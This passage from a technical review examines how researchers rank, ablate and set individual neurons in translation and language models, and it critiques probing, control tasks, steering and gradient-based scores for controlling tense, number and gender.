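The 15.8% accuracy is little evidence about what the bottom neurons encode. They rank last because the original probe gave them tiny weights, so their activations could hardly affect its output. The accuracy is barely above the 14.3% that Dalvi and colleagues got with penalties so strong that the probe presumably gave every word the same tag.

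A new probe that learns its own weights reaches 80.6% with the same neurons, so these 200 neurons do contain a lot of information about parts of speech. The original probe gave them little weight because other neurons already supplied that information, and the penalties discourage putting weight on redundant neurons. This is good evidence that the encoder distributes the information over many neurons. The distribution is uneven, since a new probe scores 8.5 points higher with the top 10% of neurons than with the bottom 10%.

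A simple baseline, which gives each known word its most frequent tag and each unknown word the most frequent tag overall, is right 91.6% of the time. That is only 1.9 points below the probe with all the neurons, so a large part of the probe's 93.5% may come from activations that merely identify the word. The evidence that activations encode more than the word's identity is stronger for semantic tags, which mark categories such as locations and months. The probe scores 90.1% on these, and the baseline 84.2%. For French morphology the probe does worse than the baseline, 88.0% against 89.5%, so its weights are an unreliable basis for ranking neurons.

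### Months and full stops, nouns and verbs

Dalvi and colleagues measured how widely the encoder spreads each category by counting the neurons that make up the first 25% of a label's total weight. Nouns, verbs and adjectives each need several dozen. End-of-sentence marks, adverbs such as "where" and "when", and German postpositions need fewer than ten. Months of the year need only a couple, but locations are spread over many neurons. The pattern follows linguists' distinction between closed classes, which have a fixed stock of words, and open classes, which keep gaining new ones.

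This makes sense, because one neuron can cover a closed class by responding to a few words. The ten words that most activate neuron 1925 in an English–French model are nine months and "presidential". Neuron 1960 responds to "no", "not", "nothing", "nor" and other negative words, though "appeal" is also in its top ten. Nouns are too numerous for a short list to cover, and many words, like "report", are nouns in one sentence and verbs in another.

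The order of the categories is more reliable than the counts, which depend on the 25% cut-off and on the penalties. Rarity may also contribute to the differences between categories. Months, for example, are much rarer than nouns. The loss adds up errors over all words, so a rare label has little influence on it, and the L1 term can remove most of that label's weights with little increase in error. Training the probe on equal numbers of months and nouns would show how much of the difference rarity explains, but Dalvi and colleagues don't report such a test.

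Dalvi and colleagues also looked for neurons that several labels share. Some neurons rank highly for all kinds of adjectives, others only for comparatives or only for superlatives. Several neurons for singular and plural future-tense verbs in a detailed set of tags correspond to a single future-tense neuron in a coarser set. They conclude that the model recognizes a hierarchy of linguistic properties. But the tags themselves form a hierarchy. Every comparative is an adjective, for example, so some overlap would appear in any model from which a probe can read the tags.

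### Translation encoder and language model

Dalvi and colleagues ran the same analysis on their LSTM language models. Probes retrained on the top 10% of neurons beat those retrained on the bottom 10% by an average of 25.5 points in the language models, but by only 12.8 points in the translation encoders. The averages cover parts of speech in French, English and German, and semantic tags in English. Dalvi and colleagues speculate from this gap that translation models distribute information more widely. They add that the difference could come from the architecture, because the encoder reads each sentence in both directions and the language model in only one.

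Their caveat matters more than it may seem. Reading in both directions doubles the number of neurons, so 10% means about 200 neurons in the encoder but only about 100 in the language model, if the latter has the two layers of 500 that its description implies. Their results for 20% of the language model's neurons allow a comparison at equal numbers:

| Model | Neurons kept | Average advantage of the top neurons |
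|---|---|---|
| translation encoder | 10%, about 200 | 12.8 points |
| language model | 10%, about 100 | 25.5 points |
| language model | 20%, about 200 | 9.9 points |

The difference between the two kinds of model is now slightly reversed. This comparison is also imperfect, because the bottom fifth of a ranking is a less extreme selection than the bottom tenth. But it leaves little support for the idea that translation makes a model spread grammar over more neurons.

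### Grammar or a list of words

A probe with enough freedom can learn a task by itself, as long as the activations identify each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, propose a way to measure this. They give every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keep it fixed, so that "committee" might be an adverb and "report" a determiner wherever they occur. A probe can succeed on this control task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang define

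$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

and regard a probe as trustworthy if it does well on the real task and badly on the control. They tested probes for English parts of speech on the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
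| one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task but memorizes far better. This supports Dalvi and colleagues' choice of a linear probe, although even a linear probe memorizes a good deal. Selectivity can also change conclusions about the model. The first layer of ELMo gives slightly better accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but probes on the second layer are more selective (31.4 against 26.0), so the first layer's higher accuracy may be due to words being easier to recognize there.

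Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied control tasks to neuron rankings. Here and in the two comparisons of rankings discussed below, a Transformer neuron is one entry of a layer's output vector, not a feed-forward unit. They retrained probes on growing sets of top-ranked neurons until accuracy came within half a point of the full probe's. For parts of speech in BERT, 400 of 9,984 neurons were enough, while tags for a word's syntactic role took 1,500. With the 400 neurons, selectivity rose from 14.5 to 31.7, which Durrani and colleagues take as a sign that their selection works. But a probe with fewer inputs can memorize less, whichever neurons it uses. They don't report the selectivity for 400 random neurons, which would separate the two explanations.

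Durrani and colleagues also tested random neurons, keeping a fifth of the network and zeroing the rest. For parts of speech in BERT, the probe scored 90.2% with the top fifth, 28.5% with a random fifth and 16.9% with the bottom fifth. For the syntactic tags, the top fifth scored 75.1% and a random fifth 71.1%, so the ranking made little difference. These gaps somewhat overstate how good the ranking is, because the researchers chose $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ with a formula that rewards a large difference between top and bottom neurons.

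Two papers criticize control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in a control task, so the control tests only memory and does not resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.5% on the control task. That would make it the least selective probe compared, but other evidence in the paper pointed the opposite way. Its explanation is that control tasks wrongly assume the model's vectors give no help with random tags. Vectors that identify words clearly make memorizing easy for any probe, so low selectivity may reflect the vectors rather than the probe.

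Despite this criticism, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to a different shortcut, recognizing position. Its probes predict whether an internal state from a language model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so one of its control tasks gives all states at the same position the same random label to measure how much a probe can achieve from position alone. A similar control would be useful for translation encoders because they have many position neurons.

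### How a good probe can hide a bad ranking

Researchers usually judge a ranking by giving its top neurons to a probe and measuring the probe's accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov's first criticism is that this accuracy depends on the quality of the probe as well as the quality of the ranking. A bad ranking may therefore score higher than a good one if it is tested with a stronger probe.

To separate the two, they combined rankings and probes freely. They worked mainly with multilingual BERT, a Transformer language model trained on many languages, and took the 768 outputs of layers 2, 7 and 12. Nine languages and 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense, number and gender, gave them 156 settings, each a combination of language, attribute and layer (not every language has every attribute). They compared three rankings:

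- Linear is Dalvi and colleagues' method with the simpler merging by average weight.
- Gaussian comes from *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020). It fits a bell-shaped distribution over all neurons together for each label. The distribution for any subset of neurons follows directly from the full one, so there is no need to retrain the probe for each subset. The method picks the best single neuron, then the neuron that adds most to it, and continues one at a time.
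- Probeless is their own method and trains no probe at all.

For Probeless, let $q(z)$ be the average activation vector of all words with label $z$. The scores of all neurons are

$$r = \sum_{z,z'} |q(z) - q(z')|$$

where the absolute value applies to each neuron separately. With two labels, a neuron's rank depends only on the distance between its two averages. If a neuron averages 0.5 on feminine words and 0.1 on masculine ones, it ranks above another that averages 0.3 and 0.2.

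Antverg and Belinkov tested seven orderings of neurons: three rankings, each used best-first and worst-first, and a random order. They gave each ordering to a linear probe and a Gaussian probe, using up to 150 neurons. If accuracy were a fair measure of rankings, a probe using a worst-first ranking should never beat a different probe using its own best-first ranking.

In almost half of the settings, every best-first ranking beat the random order, which in turn beat every worst-first ranking, as one would hope. In the other settings, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian probe was more accurate with random or worst-first neurons than the linear probe was with its own best ones. The reverse also happened, and the Gaussian probe could fall below the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

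Antverg and Belinkov attribute the Gaussian probe's successes partly to memorization, since it was less selective than the linear probe in all settings once it had enough neurons. These successes include most of the part-of-speech settings, and function words such as pronouns are easy to memorize. The Gaussian probe fails where few informative neurons follow a bell curve. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) gives independent evidence that this probe performs poorly with many neurons. A new probe beat it in half of the experiments with ten randomly chosen neurons and in 99% with 250. The neurons were not ranked, so the difference must come from the probes.

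With few neurons, the linear probe was more accurate when it used the Gaussian ranking than when it used its own. This may be because of the L2 term, which gives similar neurons similar weights. Those neurons then rank close together, so the top ten may repeat the same information, whereas the Gaussian method chooses each neuron for what it adds. With more neurons, the linear ranking did better than the Gaussian one.

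The criticism undermines comparing two methods by the accuracy each gets with its own probe. The rankings still have some value, because with the same probe, best-first usually beat random and random beat worst-first for all three methods.

### Information the model doesn't use

Antverg and Belinkov's second criticism is that a probe finds information present in the neurons whether or not the model uses it. Dalvi and colleagues' results had already suggested this, since BLEU fell less when they zeroed neurons in the probes' order than when they zeroed them in order of agreement between models. Antverg and Belinkov tested it by changing neurons inside BERT and checking which word the model then predicted. They did this only for English, Spanish and French, because they needed software that could analyze the predicted words.

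In most settings, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the output, and the choice of ranking made no clear difference. After they zeroed 600 to 700 neurons, the model made many errors, but mostly by predicting meaningless punctuation. The test may make the neurons look more dispensable than they are, because no words were hidden from BERT. The model only had to reproduce a word in its input, which probably takes far less of its capacity than filling a gap or translating.

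They then tried shifting the neurons instead. To change a word from label $z$ to label $z'$, they move each chosen neuron $j$ in the direction of the other label's average:

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j\,\bigl(q(z')_j - q(z)_j\bigr)$$

The factor $\alpha_j$ is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and falls to 0 at the bottom of the ranking. A prediction counts as a success when the word keeps its lemma (its dictionary form) but changes the attribute, so "makes" can become "made" but not "prepared". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons produced such a change in 37% of predictions. Zeroing the same neurons produced it in 0%, and left only 1% of predictions wrong.

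So the model does use these neurons for gender, and ablation alone would have missed it. But the shift differs from ablation in two ways, because it replaces information instead of removing it and it is also very large. If a neuron averages 0.2 for feminine words and 0.3 for masculine ones, a factor of 8 takes a feminine word from 0.2 to 1.0, far beyond the masculine average. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, that is a dose of −15, where −1 would be a full swap. Antverg and Belinkov tried factors from 1 to 12 and found few successes at the low end. Researchers who changed the tense of translations also set neurons to chosen values instead of zeroing them.

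The success rates vary a lot between attributes. The table shows layer 2, with the share of successful changes at the point where further neurons stop helping, and the number of neurons at that point:

| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| French tense | 10% (110) | 1% (90) | 13% (70) |
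| English number | 4% (70) | 2% (60) | 6% (90) |

Probeless has the highest success rate in most settings, often with the fewest neurons, but it also causes more errors of other kinds. The Gaussian method, which did well with probes, usually comes last. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, Linear is about as good as Probeless.

Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select neurons that the model uses. But their test favours Probeless, which ranks neurons by the distance between the labels' averages, because the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to that same distance. For an attribute with two labels, the top 50 Probeless neurons are therefore the 50 that can move furthest. Another ranking may do worse only because its neurons move less, and the paper doesn't compare shifts of equal total size. Antverg and Belinkov found a version of this fault in earlier work, where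 the same method was used to produce a ranking and to evaluate it. Their general point still holds, because a random order had little effect and the worst-first orders had none. The rankings do separate neurons that influence the attribute from those that don't.

### A vote among ranking methods

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, looked for a way to judge rankings without relying on a probe's accuracy. They first confirmed that a probe can score well even with random neurons. In a yes-or-no test on parts of speech in BERT, where guessing would be right half the time, a probe scored 81% with 30 random neurons and 92% with 100. With 100 neurons from the rankings they tested, it scored 95% to 98%.

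Their solution is a vote. Six methods each name their top 10, 30 or 50 neurons for a label, and a method gets a high score if the others name the same neurons. The assumption resembles the one behind agreement between models, with ranking methods in place of separately trained models. Four of the six are Probeless, Gaussian, linguistic correlation analysis and IoU, which measures how often a neuron is highly active on exactly the words that have the label. The remaining two are linear probes with only one of the two penalties. These are the scores for parts of speech in BERT, from a version of the vote in which higher places count for more:

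| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.53 |
| Linguistic correlation analysis (L1 and L2) | 0.51 |
| Linear probe with L1 only | 0.47 |
| IoU | 0.37 |
| Linear probe with L2 only | 0.36 |
| Gaussian | 0.17 |
| Random neurons | 0.02 |

Probeless and linguistic correlation analysis shared up to 66% of their top neurons. Fan and colleagues find this convincing because one method compares averages and the other trains a probe. The probe with only the L2 penalty had the highest accuracy in the earlier test but is near the bottom here, which again shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor measure of how well it ranks neurons.

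The top three methods are less independent than they look. Linguistic correlation analysis and the L1 probe differ only in the L2 term and agree on up to 64% of their neurons, so each gains from the other's vote. Fan and colleagues warn about such voting blocs, but Probeless may belong to this one too. Fan and colleagues trained the probes on equal numbers of words with and without the label. With balanced data, if a strong L1 penalty holds all the weights at zero and then gradually weakens, the first neuron to get a nonzero weight is the one whose average differs most between the two groups, which is also the neuron Probeless ranks first. Some of the 66% therefore follows from the arithmetic, although the rankings diverge further down because the probe accounts for information already supplied by other neurons.

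The vote's results differ between layers. For BERT, the score of linguistic correlation analysis falls from 0.54 in layer 6 to 0.39 in layer 12, while Probeless's score falls only from 0.55 to 0.52. Fan and colleagues attribute this to strongly correlated neurons in the last layer, where many different sets of neurons work almost equally well for a probe.

The low score of the Gaussian method is harder to interpret. Antverg and Belinkov found that its ranking was the best for small sets of neurons when they measured accuracy, but among the worst when they changed the model's output. A vote among methods can't settle whether the ranking is good, because the only method to find the right neurons would also come last.

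## Changing tense, number and gender by setting a neuron's value

Setting a neuron to a chosen value is a stronger test of whether it matters than zeroing it. Zeroing an important neuron should make translations worse, but so does almost any damage to a model. Setting its value should change the output in a direction chosen in advance. Suppose a neuron carries information about tense to the decoder. If an experimenter sets it to its usual present-tense value when the source verb is in the past tense, the translation should contain a present-tense verb, which random damage would rarely cause.

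Bau and colleagues also had a practical motive. Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". In September 2018, Google Translate turned the Turkish for "o is a doctor" into "he is a doctor" and the Turkish for "o is a nurse" into "she is a nurse". (Google soon began offering both versions for this example.) If a user knows from another source that the doctor is a woman, setting the gender inside the model could correct the translation.

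### The protocol

The experiment uses the encoder of an English–Spanish LSTM model and a set of sentences with reference translations. For each property, such as tense, Bau and colleagues do the following:

1. Run an automatic tagger on the English sentences and their Spanish references to label the property.
2. Use an alignment program, trained on 2 million UN sentences, to link each English word to its Spanish counterpart.
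3. For every encoder neuron, test how well its activation on an English word predicts the label of the linked Spanish word, using the same bell-curve classifier as before.
4. Run the encoder as usual. On each word with the label they want to change, set the top $k$ neurons from step 3 to a value $\alpha$, and let the decoder translate.
5. Tag the new translation and align it with the source. The change is a success if the English word now has a Spanish counterpart with the desired label.

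In "The committee published its report", the aligner would link "published" to "publicó", which the tagger labels as past. The experimenter then sets the value of the tense neuron in the vector for "published" and leaves the other four vectors unchanged. If the decoder outputs "publica", the change counts as a success.

Step 3 uses Spanish labels because the English word may lack the property, as with the gender of nouns. The tense neuron described earlier was found using English labels, so the two searches may find different neurons.

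### The value and its sign

Bau and colleagues compute the new value as

$$\alpha = \mu_1 + \beta\,(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

where $\mu_1$ is the neuron's mean activation for the class they change from, $\mu_2$ is its mean for the class they change to, and $\beta$ controls the strength. Take an invented neuron that averages −0.4 on past-tense verbs and 0.6 on present-tense ones. To change past to present, $\mu_1 = -0.4$ and $\mu_2 = 0.6$, which gives these values:

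| $\beta$ | $\alpha$ | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.4 | far on the past side |
| 0 | −0.4 | past mean |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | halfway |
| −1 | 0.6 | present mean |
| −2 | 1.6 | far on the present side |

With the formula as printed, a positive $\beta$ makes the verb more strongly past, and only a negative one moves it towards the present. The published paper and the earlier preprint by Bau and colleagues define the two means in the same way. Either the experiments used negative values of $\beta$, or the definitions of $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are swapped. The second explanation seems more natural, because $\beta = 0$ would then give exactly the target mean and larger values would overshoot it. The reported success rates don't depend on which explanation is right, since Bau and colleagues tried a range of strengths and kept the best, but anyone repeating the experiment needs to check the sign.

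When the neuron starts at its class mean, the printed formula gives a dose of $1 + 2\beta$ on Ahmad and colleagues' scale. A $\beta$ of −1 is therefore a full swap, and a $\beta$ of −0.5 removes the distinction between the classes.

### Success rates

| Change | Neurons set | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| past to present | 1 | 67% |
| present to past | 1 | 49% |
| number | 5 | 37% |
| gender | 5 | 21% |

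For tense, Bau and colleagues also report what happened to each verb at the best setting:

| Change | Desired tense | Original tense | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| past to present | 820 | 85 | 9 | 311 | 1,225 |
| present to past | 1,586 | 256 | 30 | 1,363 | 3,235 |

Only 7% to 8% of the verbs kept their original tense. Most of the failures, 77% in one direction and 83% in the other, were words that had no tensed counterpart in the translation. These words also account for most of the gap between the 67% and 49% success rates. Translations with one clear tense had the desired tense in 91% of cases for past to present and 86% for present to past.

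Bau and colleagues call the loss of tense a partial success, which may be generous. A Spanish translation can turn a verb into a noun or an infinitive without any intervention, and a garbled translation may leave the aligner with no tensed word to link to. The counts don't include the unmodified translations, so it's unclear how many of the 311 words lost their tense because of the change to the neuron.

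The changes to the past tense cannot be explained by a damaged model falling back on the more common tense regardless of what the neuron does. Present-tense verbs are about 2.6 times as common as past-tense ones in this test, so such a fallback could explain some of the 820 verbs that changed to the present, but not the 1,586 that changed to the past. Bau and colleagues report no run with a random neuron set to similar values, which would have measured the fallback directly. They also chose the best strength and reported the success rate on the same sentences, though with more than 1,000 verbs this should inflate the rate only slightly.

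At the best tense setting, the model lost about 2 BLEU points. Some of this loss is unavoidable because the reference translations keep the original tense, so a verb that changes as intended no longer matches them. The drop in BLEU therefore doesn't measure how much unintended damage the change did.

### "The interested parties"

Bau and colleagues illustrate the effect of different values with a number neuron that is negative for plural nouns and positive for singular ones. They set it only on the word "parties":

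| Value | Spanish translation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | abiertas particulares | plural |
| −0.5 | Observaciones interesadas | plural |
| −0.25 to 0 | Las partes interesadas | plural |
| 0.125 | La parte interesada | singular |
| 0.25 | Cuestion interesada | singular |
| 0.5 and 1 | Gran útil | singular |

Between 0 and 0.125, the translation changes from "the interested parties" to "the interested party". The article and the adjective change too, although Bau and colleagues altered only the vector for the noun. They attribute this to patterns the decoder has learned from Spanish. After "La parte", it would almost always produce "interesada" rather than "interesadas". The article is harder to explain this way because it comes before the noun. Presumably the decoder's attention already draws on the vector for "parties" when it produces "La".

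Stronger values still produce the intended number but ruin the meaning. "Observaciones interesadas" means "interested observations", and "Gran útil" is roughly "great useful". Both contain a word with the intended number, so they could count as successes in step 5 if the aligner linked that word to "parties". The success rates measure only whether a grammatical label changed, so they can include bad translations.

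All the values in this table are between −1 and 1, the range of an LSTM neuron. In the tense examples, Bau and colleagues changed "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" to the present by using 10 for Arabic, −1 for Russian, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese. If these numbers are activations, as the notation suggests, most of them are far outside the range in which the decoder learned to work. In Chinese, which doesn't mark tense, the large value made the model add an expression for an action in progress, so the sentence meant "is supporting". In Arabic, the change also altered the phrasing, to "the efforts that the authorities invest".

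In Spanish, the tense changed without an extreme value. Setting the neuron to 0 gave the present tense "apoya" instead of "apoyó", and setting it to −3 gave the imperfect "apoyaba", another past form. Ordinary ablation on that word would therefore have switched this sentence to the present rather than removing its tense. Bau and colleagues describe all these examples as cherry-picked, so the examples show the method at its best.

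### Why gender resists

Bau and colleagues conjecture that number and gender are harder to control than tense because the model distributes them over more neurons. But they also report that setting more than five neurons didn't help, which is some evidence against the conjecture. If the rest of the gender signal were in other neurons, setting those too should raise the success rate, unless the extra changes do enough damage elsewhere to cancel the gain.

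Another possible explanation is Spanish grammar. Nearly every Spanish verb has past and present forms, and most nouns have a singular and a plural, but a noun for a thing usually has only one gender. "Comité" is always masculine and "resolución" always feminine, so the decoder can't change their gender by changing the ending and has to find a different noun. It did this well in one of the published examples, where "Cuestiones relativas a la información" became "Temas relativos a la información" with hardly any change in meaning. In the other, the feminine "partes" became the masculine "partidos". Bau and colleagues call these synonyms, but "partido" normally means a political party, and the adjective that followed, "interados", isn't a Spanish word.

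The 21% success rate may therefore partly reflect how often Spanish has a suitable synonym of the other gender. The experiment was motivated by words for people, such as "enfermero" and "enfermera" (male and female nurse), where the decoder would need to change only the ending. Bau and colleagues don't report a separate success rate for these words. Antverg and Belinkov had a higher success rate for Spanish gender in multilingual BERT, counting only changes within the same dictionary word. This suggests that gender is easier to change when the word has both forms, though their model and task were different.

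### Learning the neurons and their values together

Bau and colleagues choose neurons with a classifier and then try different strengths, but the five neurons that best predict a property aren't necessarily the best five to set. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) search for the neurons and their values together. They used the LSTM language model that Lakretz and colleagues had studied by zeroing one unit at a time, so their results are not about translation.

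Their intervention replaces the vector $h$ for a word with

$$\hat{h} = (1-m)\odot h + m \odot b$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Each entry of the mask $m$ is 0 or 1. If it is 0, the neuron keeps its activation, and if it is 1, the neuron takes the learned value from $b$. Let $d$ be the word that the unmodified model prefers, such as "greets", and $t$ the alternative, "greet". Training looks for a mask and values that make the ratio

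$$\frac{p(d \mid \hat{h})}{p(t \mid \hat{h})}$$

as small as possible, subject to a limit on the number of ones in the mask. The intervention succeeds on a sentence if the ratio drops below 1, because the model then prefers the alternative.

There are too many groups of neurons to try them all, and gradients can't guide the search directly because a mask entry that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient. De Cao and colleagues therefore let the entries take values between 0 and 1 during training, using a method that still makes exact zeros likely, and round them afterwards. The training objective also penalizes changes to the model's predictions at other positions, so the search favours neurons that have no other function.

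They tested two kinds of choice. One was singular or plural verbs. The other was "he" or "she" in sentences such as "The economist … because he/she", built from 17 templates and 169 occupations. They set the neurons either only at the subject or at every word before the prediction:

| Choice | Where the neurons are set | Success | Units set, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| verb number | subject only | 88.8% | 5.0 |
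| verb number | every word | 99.3% | 3.3 |
| he or she | subject only | 95.8% | 5.7 |
| he or she | every word | 100% | 3.3 |

Setting the neurons at every word works better than setting them only at the subject, but it disturbs other predictions more. Averaged over positions, the divergence from the original model's word probabilities was 0.075 for both number and gender, compared with 0.032 for number and 0.009 for gender with the subject-only change.

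The search also shows that testing units one by one can miss relevant units. When De Cao and colleagues intervened at every word to change verb number, they found unit 776 in all 25 runs and unit 988 in 44% of them, the two units that stood out in the study by Lakretz and colleagues. Units 79 and 498 also appeared in every run, but zeroing single units had not revealed either. A learned value can be very different from zero. For unit 776, it was −1.00 for singular verbs and 0.52 for plural ones.

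When De Cao and colleagues intervened only at the subject, the search chose units 79, 93, 498 and 630 in every run and never chose 776 or 988. They suggest that the chosen units start the memory of number, which other units or the LSTM's memory cells then keep. If so, which neurons "carry number" depends on whether the experimenter intervenes when the model first stores it or while the model is holding it, and a ranking based on one moment in the sentence would miss part of the mechanism.

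Fewer than six units are enough to switch between "he" and "she", even though gender seemed too distributed to control. This task is much easier than changing a Spanish noun, however. One pronoun only has to become more likely than the other, in sentences with a fixed pattern, and the training optimizes the values for exactly this choice. Most of the learned values for gender are at or close to the limits of −1 and 1, and a few units set to such extreme values may override information that the model normally spreads over many others. Finding a small group of units that can change an output is therefore weaker evidence for localization than it seems, and the same caution applies to Bau and colleagues' single tense neuron.

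### Steering language models while they translate

Recent studies mostly change directions instead of single neurons. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, did this in a translation task. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's vector $x$ as a sum of learned directions $v_i$:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + \epsilon$$

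Here $b$ is a constant, $\epsilon$ is the error that remains, and most of the strengths $f_i$ are zero for any given word. Each direction is called a feature and is meant to represent one recognizable thing more often than a neuron does. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the languages they compared share many features. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

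*Finding and Ablating the Neurons That Matter in Neural Machine Translation* tested changes to tense, number and gender in translation between English, French, German and Turkish, leaving out gender for Turkish, which doesn't have it. For each property, the paper picked one feature by looking at what activated it, set the feature's strength to a multiple of its highest value in ordinary text, and left the other terms unchanged. Each setting had 64 examples. Changing a single feature was often enough to change the property, but for some properties it often wasn't.

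They also measured selectivity, the share of translations in which no other property changed. Changes to other properties were generally rare, even though the features for singular and masculine overlap by 40.6%, compared with 13.9% for an average pair of properties. Bau and colleagues didn't check for this, so some of their tense changes may have altered other properties too.

The method needed separate tuning for different properties and languages, and it typically had to push features beyond their normal range. Sometimes the model then produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated endlessly. Brinkmann and colleagues judged success by applying probes to the finished translations, but a probe labels nonsense too. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) counts degenerate outputs separately. If 60 of 100 outputs have the desired tense but 15 of those 60 are degenerate,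 the success rate is 60% and the efficacy is 45%. The study steered two models and found tense easier to change than aspect, which marks, for example, whether an action is still in progress. Its "translation" task rewrites a sentence in another tense or aspect, not in another language.

Steering a model's style can switch its output to another language, which would be disastrous in translation. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) steered along autoencoder features to make text completions in nine languages more formal or less formal. About 10% of the completions switched language, almost always to English, and more did so when steered towards informal text. Completions stayed in the right language more than 95% of the time in Hebrew, Russian and Japanese, and more than 80% of the time in the other six languages.

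*Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization* (2025) applies the idea to the styles of individual human translators. It compares a layer's activations on 20 examples in a translator's style with those on 20 ordinary machine translations, then adds twice the average difference to the layer's activations while the model translates. This preserves the variation between words because each neuron's activation shifts by the same amount on every word, whereas Bau and colleagues' method sets a neuron to the same value on every word it changes.

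Single neurons haven't disappeared from this work. You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026), in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, looked for feed-forward neurons that are unusually active on feminine, masculine or gender-neutral English sentences. They then asked Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 to rewrite sentences in one of these forms, while switching off the neurons for the other two. This is ablation, but with a predicted direction. Two annotators judged 200 outputs with and without the intervention:

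| Judgement | Annotator | Prompt alone | Prompt and neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct target gender | 1 | 85.4% | 99.0% |
| correct target gender | 2 | 86.9% | 94.4% |
| meaning preserved | 1 | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| meaning preserved | 2 | 93.4% | 85.9% |

Both annotators saw better control of gender but disagreed about whether any meaning was lost. In some settings, the effects were smaller when measured by automatic word counts. When You and colleagues kept only the feminine neurons in Qwen 2.5 active, the share of feminine words rose by 0.17 percentage points on their larger dataset, or about one extra feminine word in every 30 sentences of 20 words. For gender-neutral rewriting with Llama 3.1, the share of neutral words fell by 0.31 points on the same dataset.

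The prompt alone produced the right gender in about 86% of cases. This baseline is much harder to beat than the one Bau and colleagues faced, because nobody could ask an LSTM translation model for a feminine form in plain words. Setting neuron values may still be useful when a model stops following such requests. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) reports that when developers train a model further on translation data, general methods against forgetting don't preserve its ability to follow translation-specific instructions.

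Its test for gender has the model translate a sentence about a person using the opposite gender forms, then checks that the translation contains no forms specific to the original gender. A translation that left the person out would pass this check, but it would fail Bau and colleagues' protocol, which requires a Spanish word with the desired gender.

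## Gradient and activity scores in multilingual Transformer translation models

Lakretz and colleagues could zero every unit in turn because their language model had only 1,300 units. A translation Transformer of the original size has 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each of 12 layers, or 24,576 in total. Ablating them one at a time means translating the test set 24,576 times. A multilingual model uses one set of parameters for many languages, so each ablation must be tested in every translation direction. With 4,096 neurons per layer and 60 directions, the total is about 2.9 million runs. Researchers therefore estimate the effect of an ablation from gradients, or count how often each neuron is active.

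### Estimating an ablation from a gradient

Let $L$ be the model's loss on a sentence, which is low when the model gives the words of the reference translation a high probability. Hold everything else fixed and treat $L$ as a function of one neuron's activation $h$. An ablation measures $L(0) - L(h)$. If the function is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives

$$L(0) = L(h) - h\,L'(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 L''(\xi)$$

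for some $\xi$ between 0 and $h$. Dropping the last term leaves the first-order estimate

$$L(0) - L(h) \approx -h\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

Its absolute value, $|h\,\partial L/\partial h|$, is the Taylor score. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the model, computes the gradients for all neurons in one backward pass, so one forward and one backward pass per sentence replace 24,576 ablation runs.

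The estimate is good when the loss is close to a straight line between $h$ and 0. Suppose a model is choosing between two Spanish words, and $z$ is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the correct one. The loss is then $\log(1+e^{-z})$. Neurons A and B each have an activation of 1, but A adds 0.2 to $z$ and B adds 6:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ with the neuron | 0.5 | 6 |
| $z$ without it | 0.3 | 0 |
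| real increase in loss | 0.080 | 0.691 |
| Taylor estimate | 0.076 | 0.015 |

The estimate is about 6% too low for A and too low by a factor of 47 for B. Removing B lowers the model's certainty from 99.8% to 50%, but the loss curve is almost flat at $z = 6$, so the gradient is tiny and the Taylor score ranks B below A. Cases like B are not unusual, because a well-trained model is nearly certain of many words. The Taylor score therefore undervalues a neuron most on the words where the neuron does most to make the model certain.

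The score also has the weaknesses of the ablation experiment it estimates. Zero may be an unnatural value for a neuron, although replacing $-h$ with $c-h$ gives the estimate for any other constant $c$. Redundancy between neurons can also give important neurons low scores, just as it can make ablating a single neuron have little effect.

### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients deal with the flat curve by measuring the slope at many points between zero and the real activation:

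$$L(0) - L(h) = -h\int_0^1 L'(\alpha h)\,d\alpha$$

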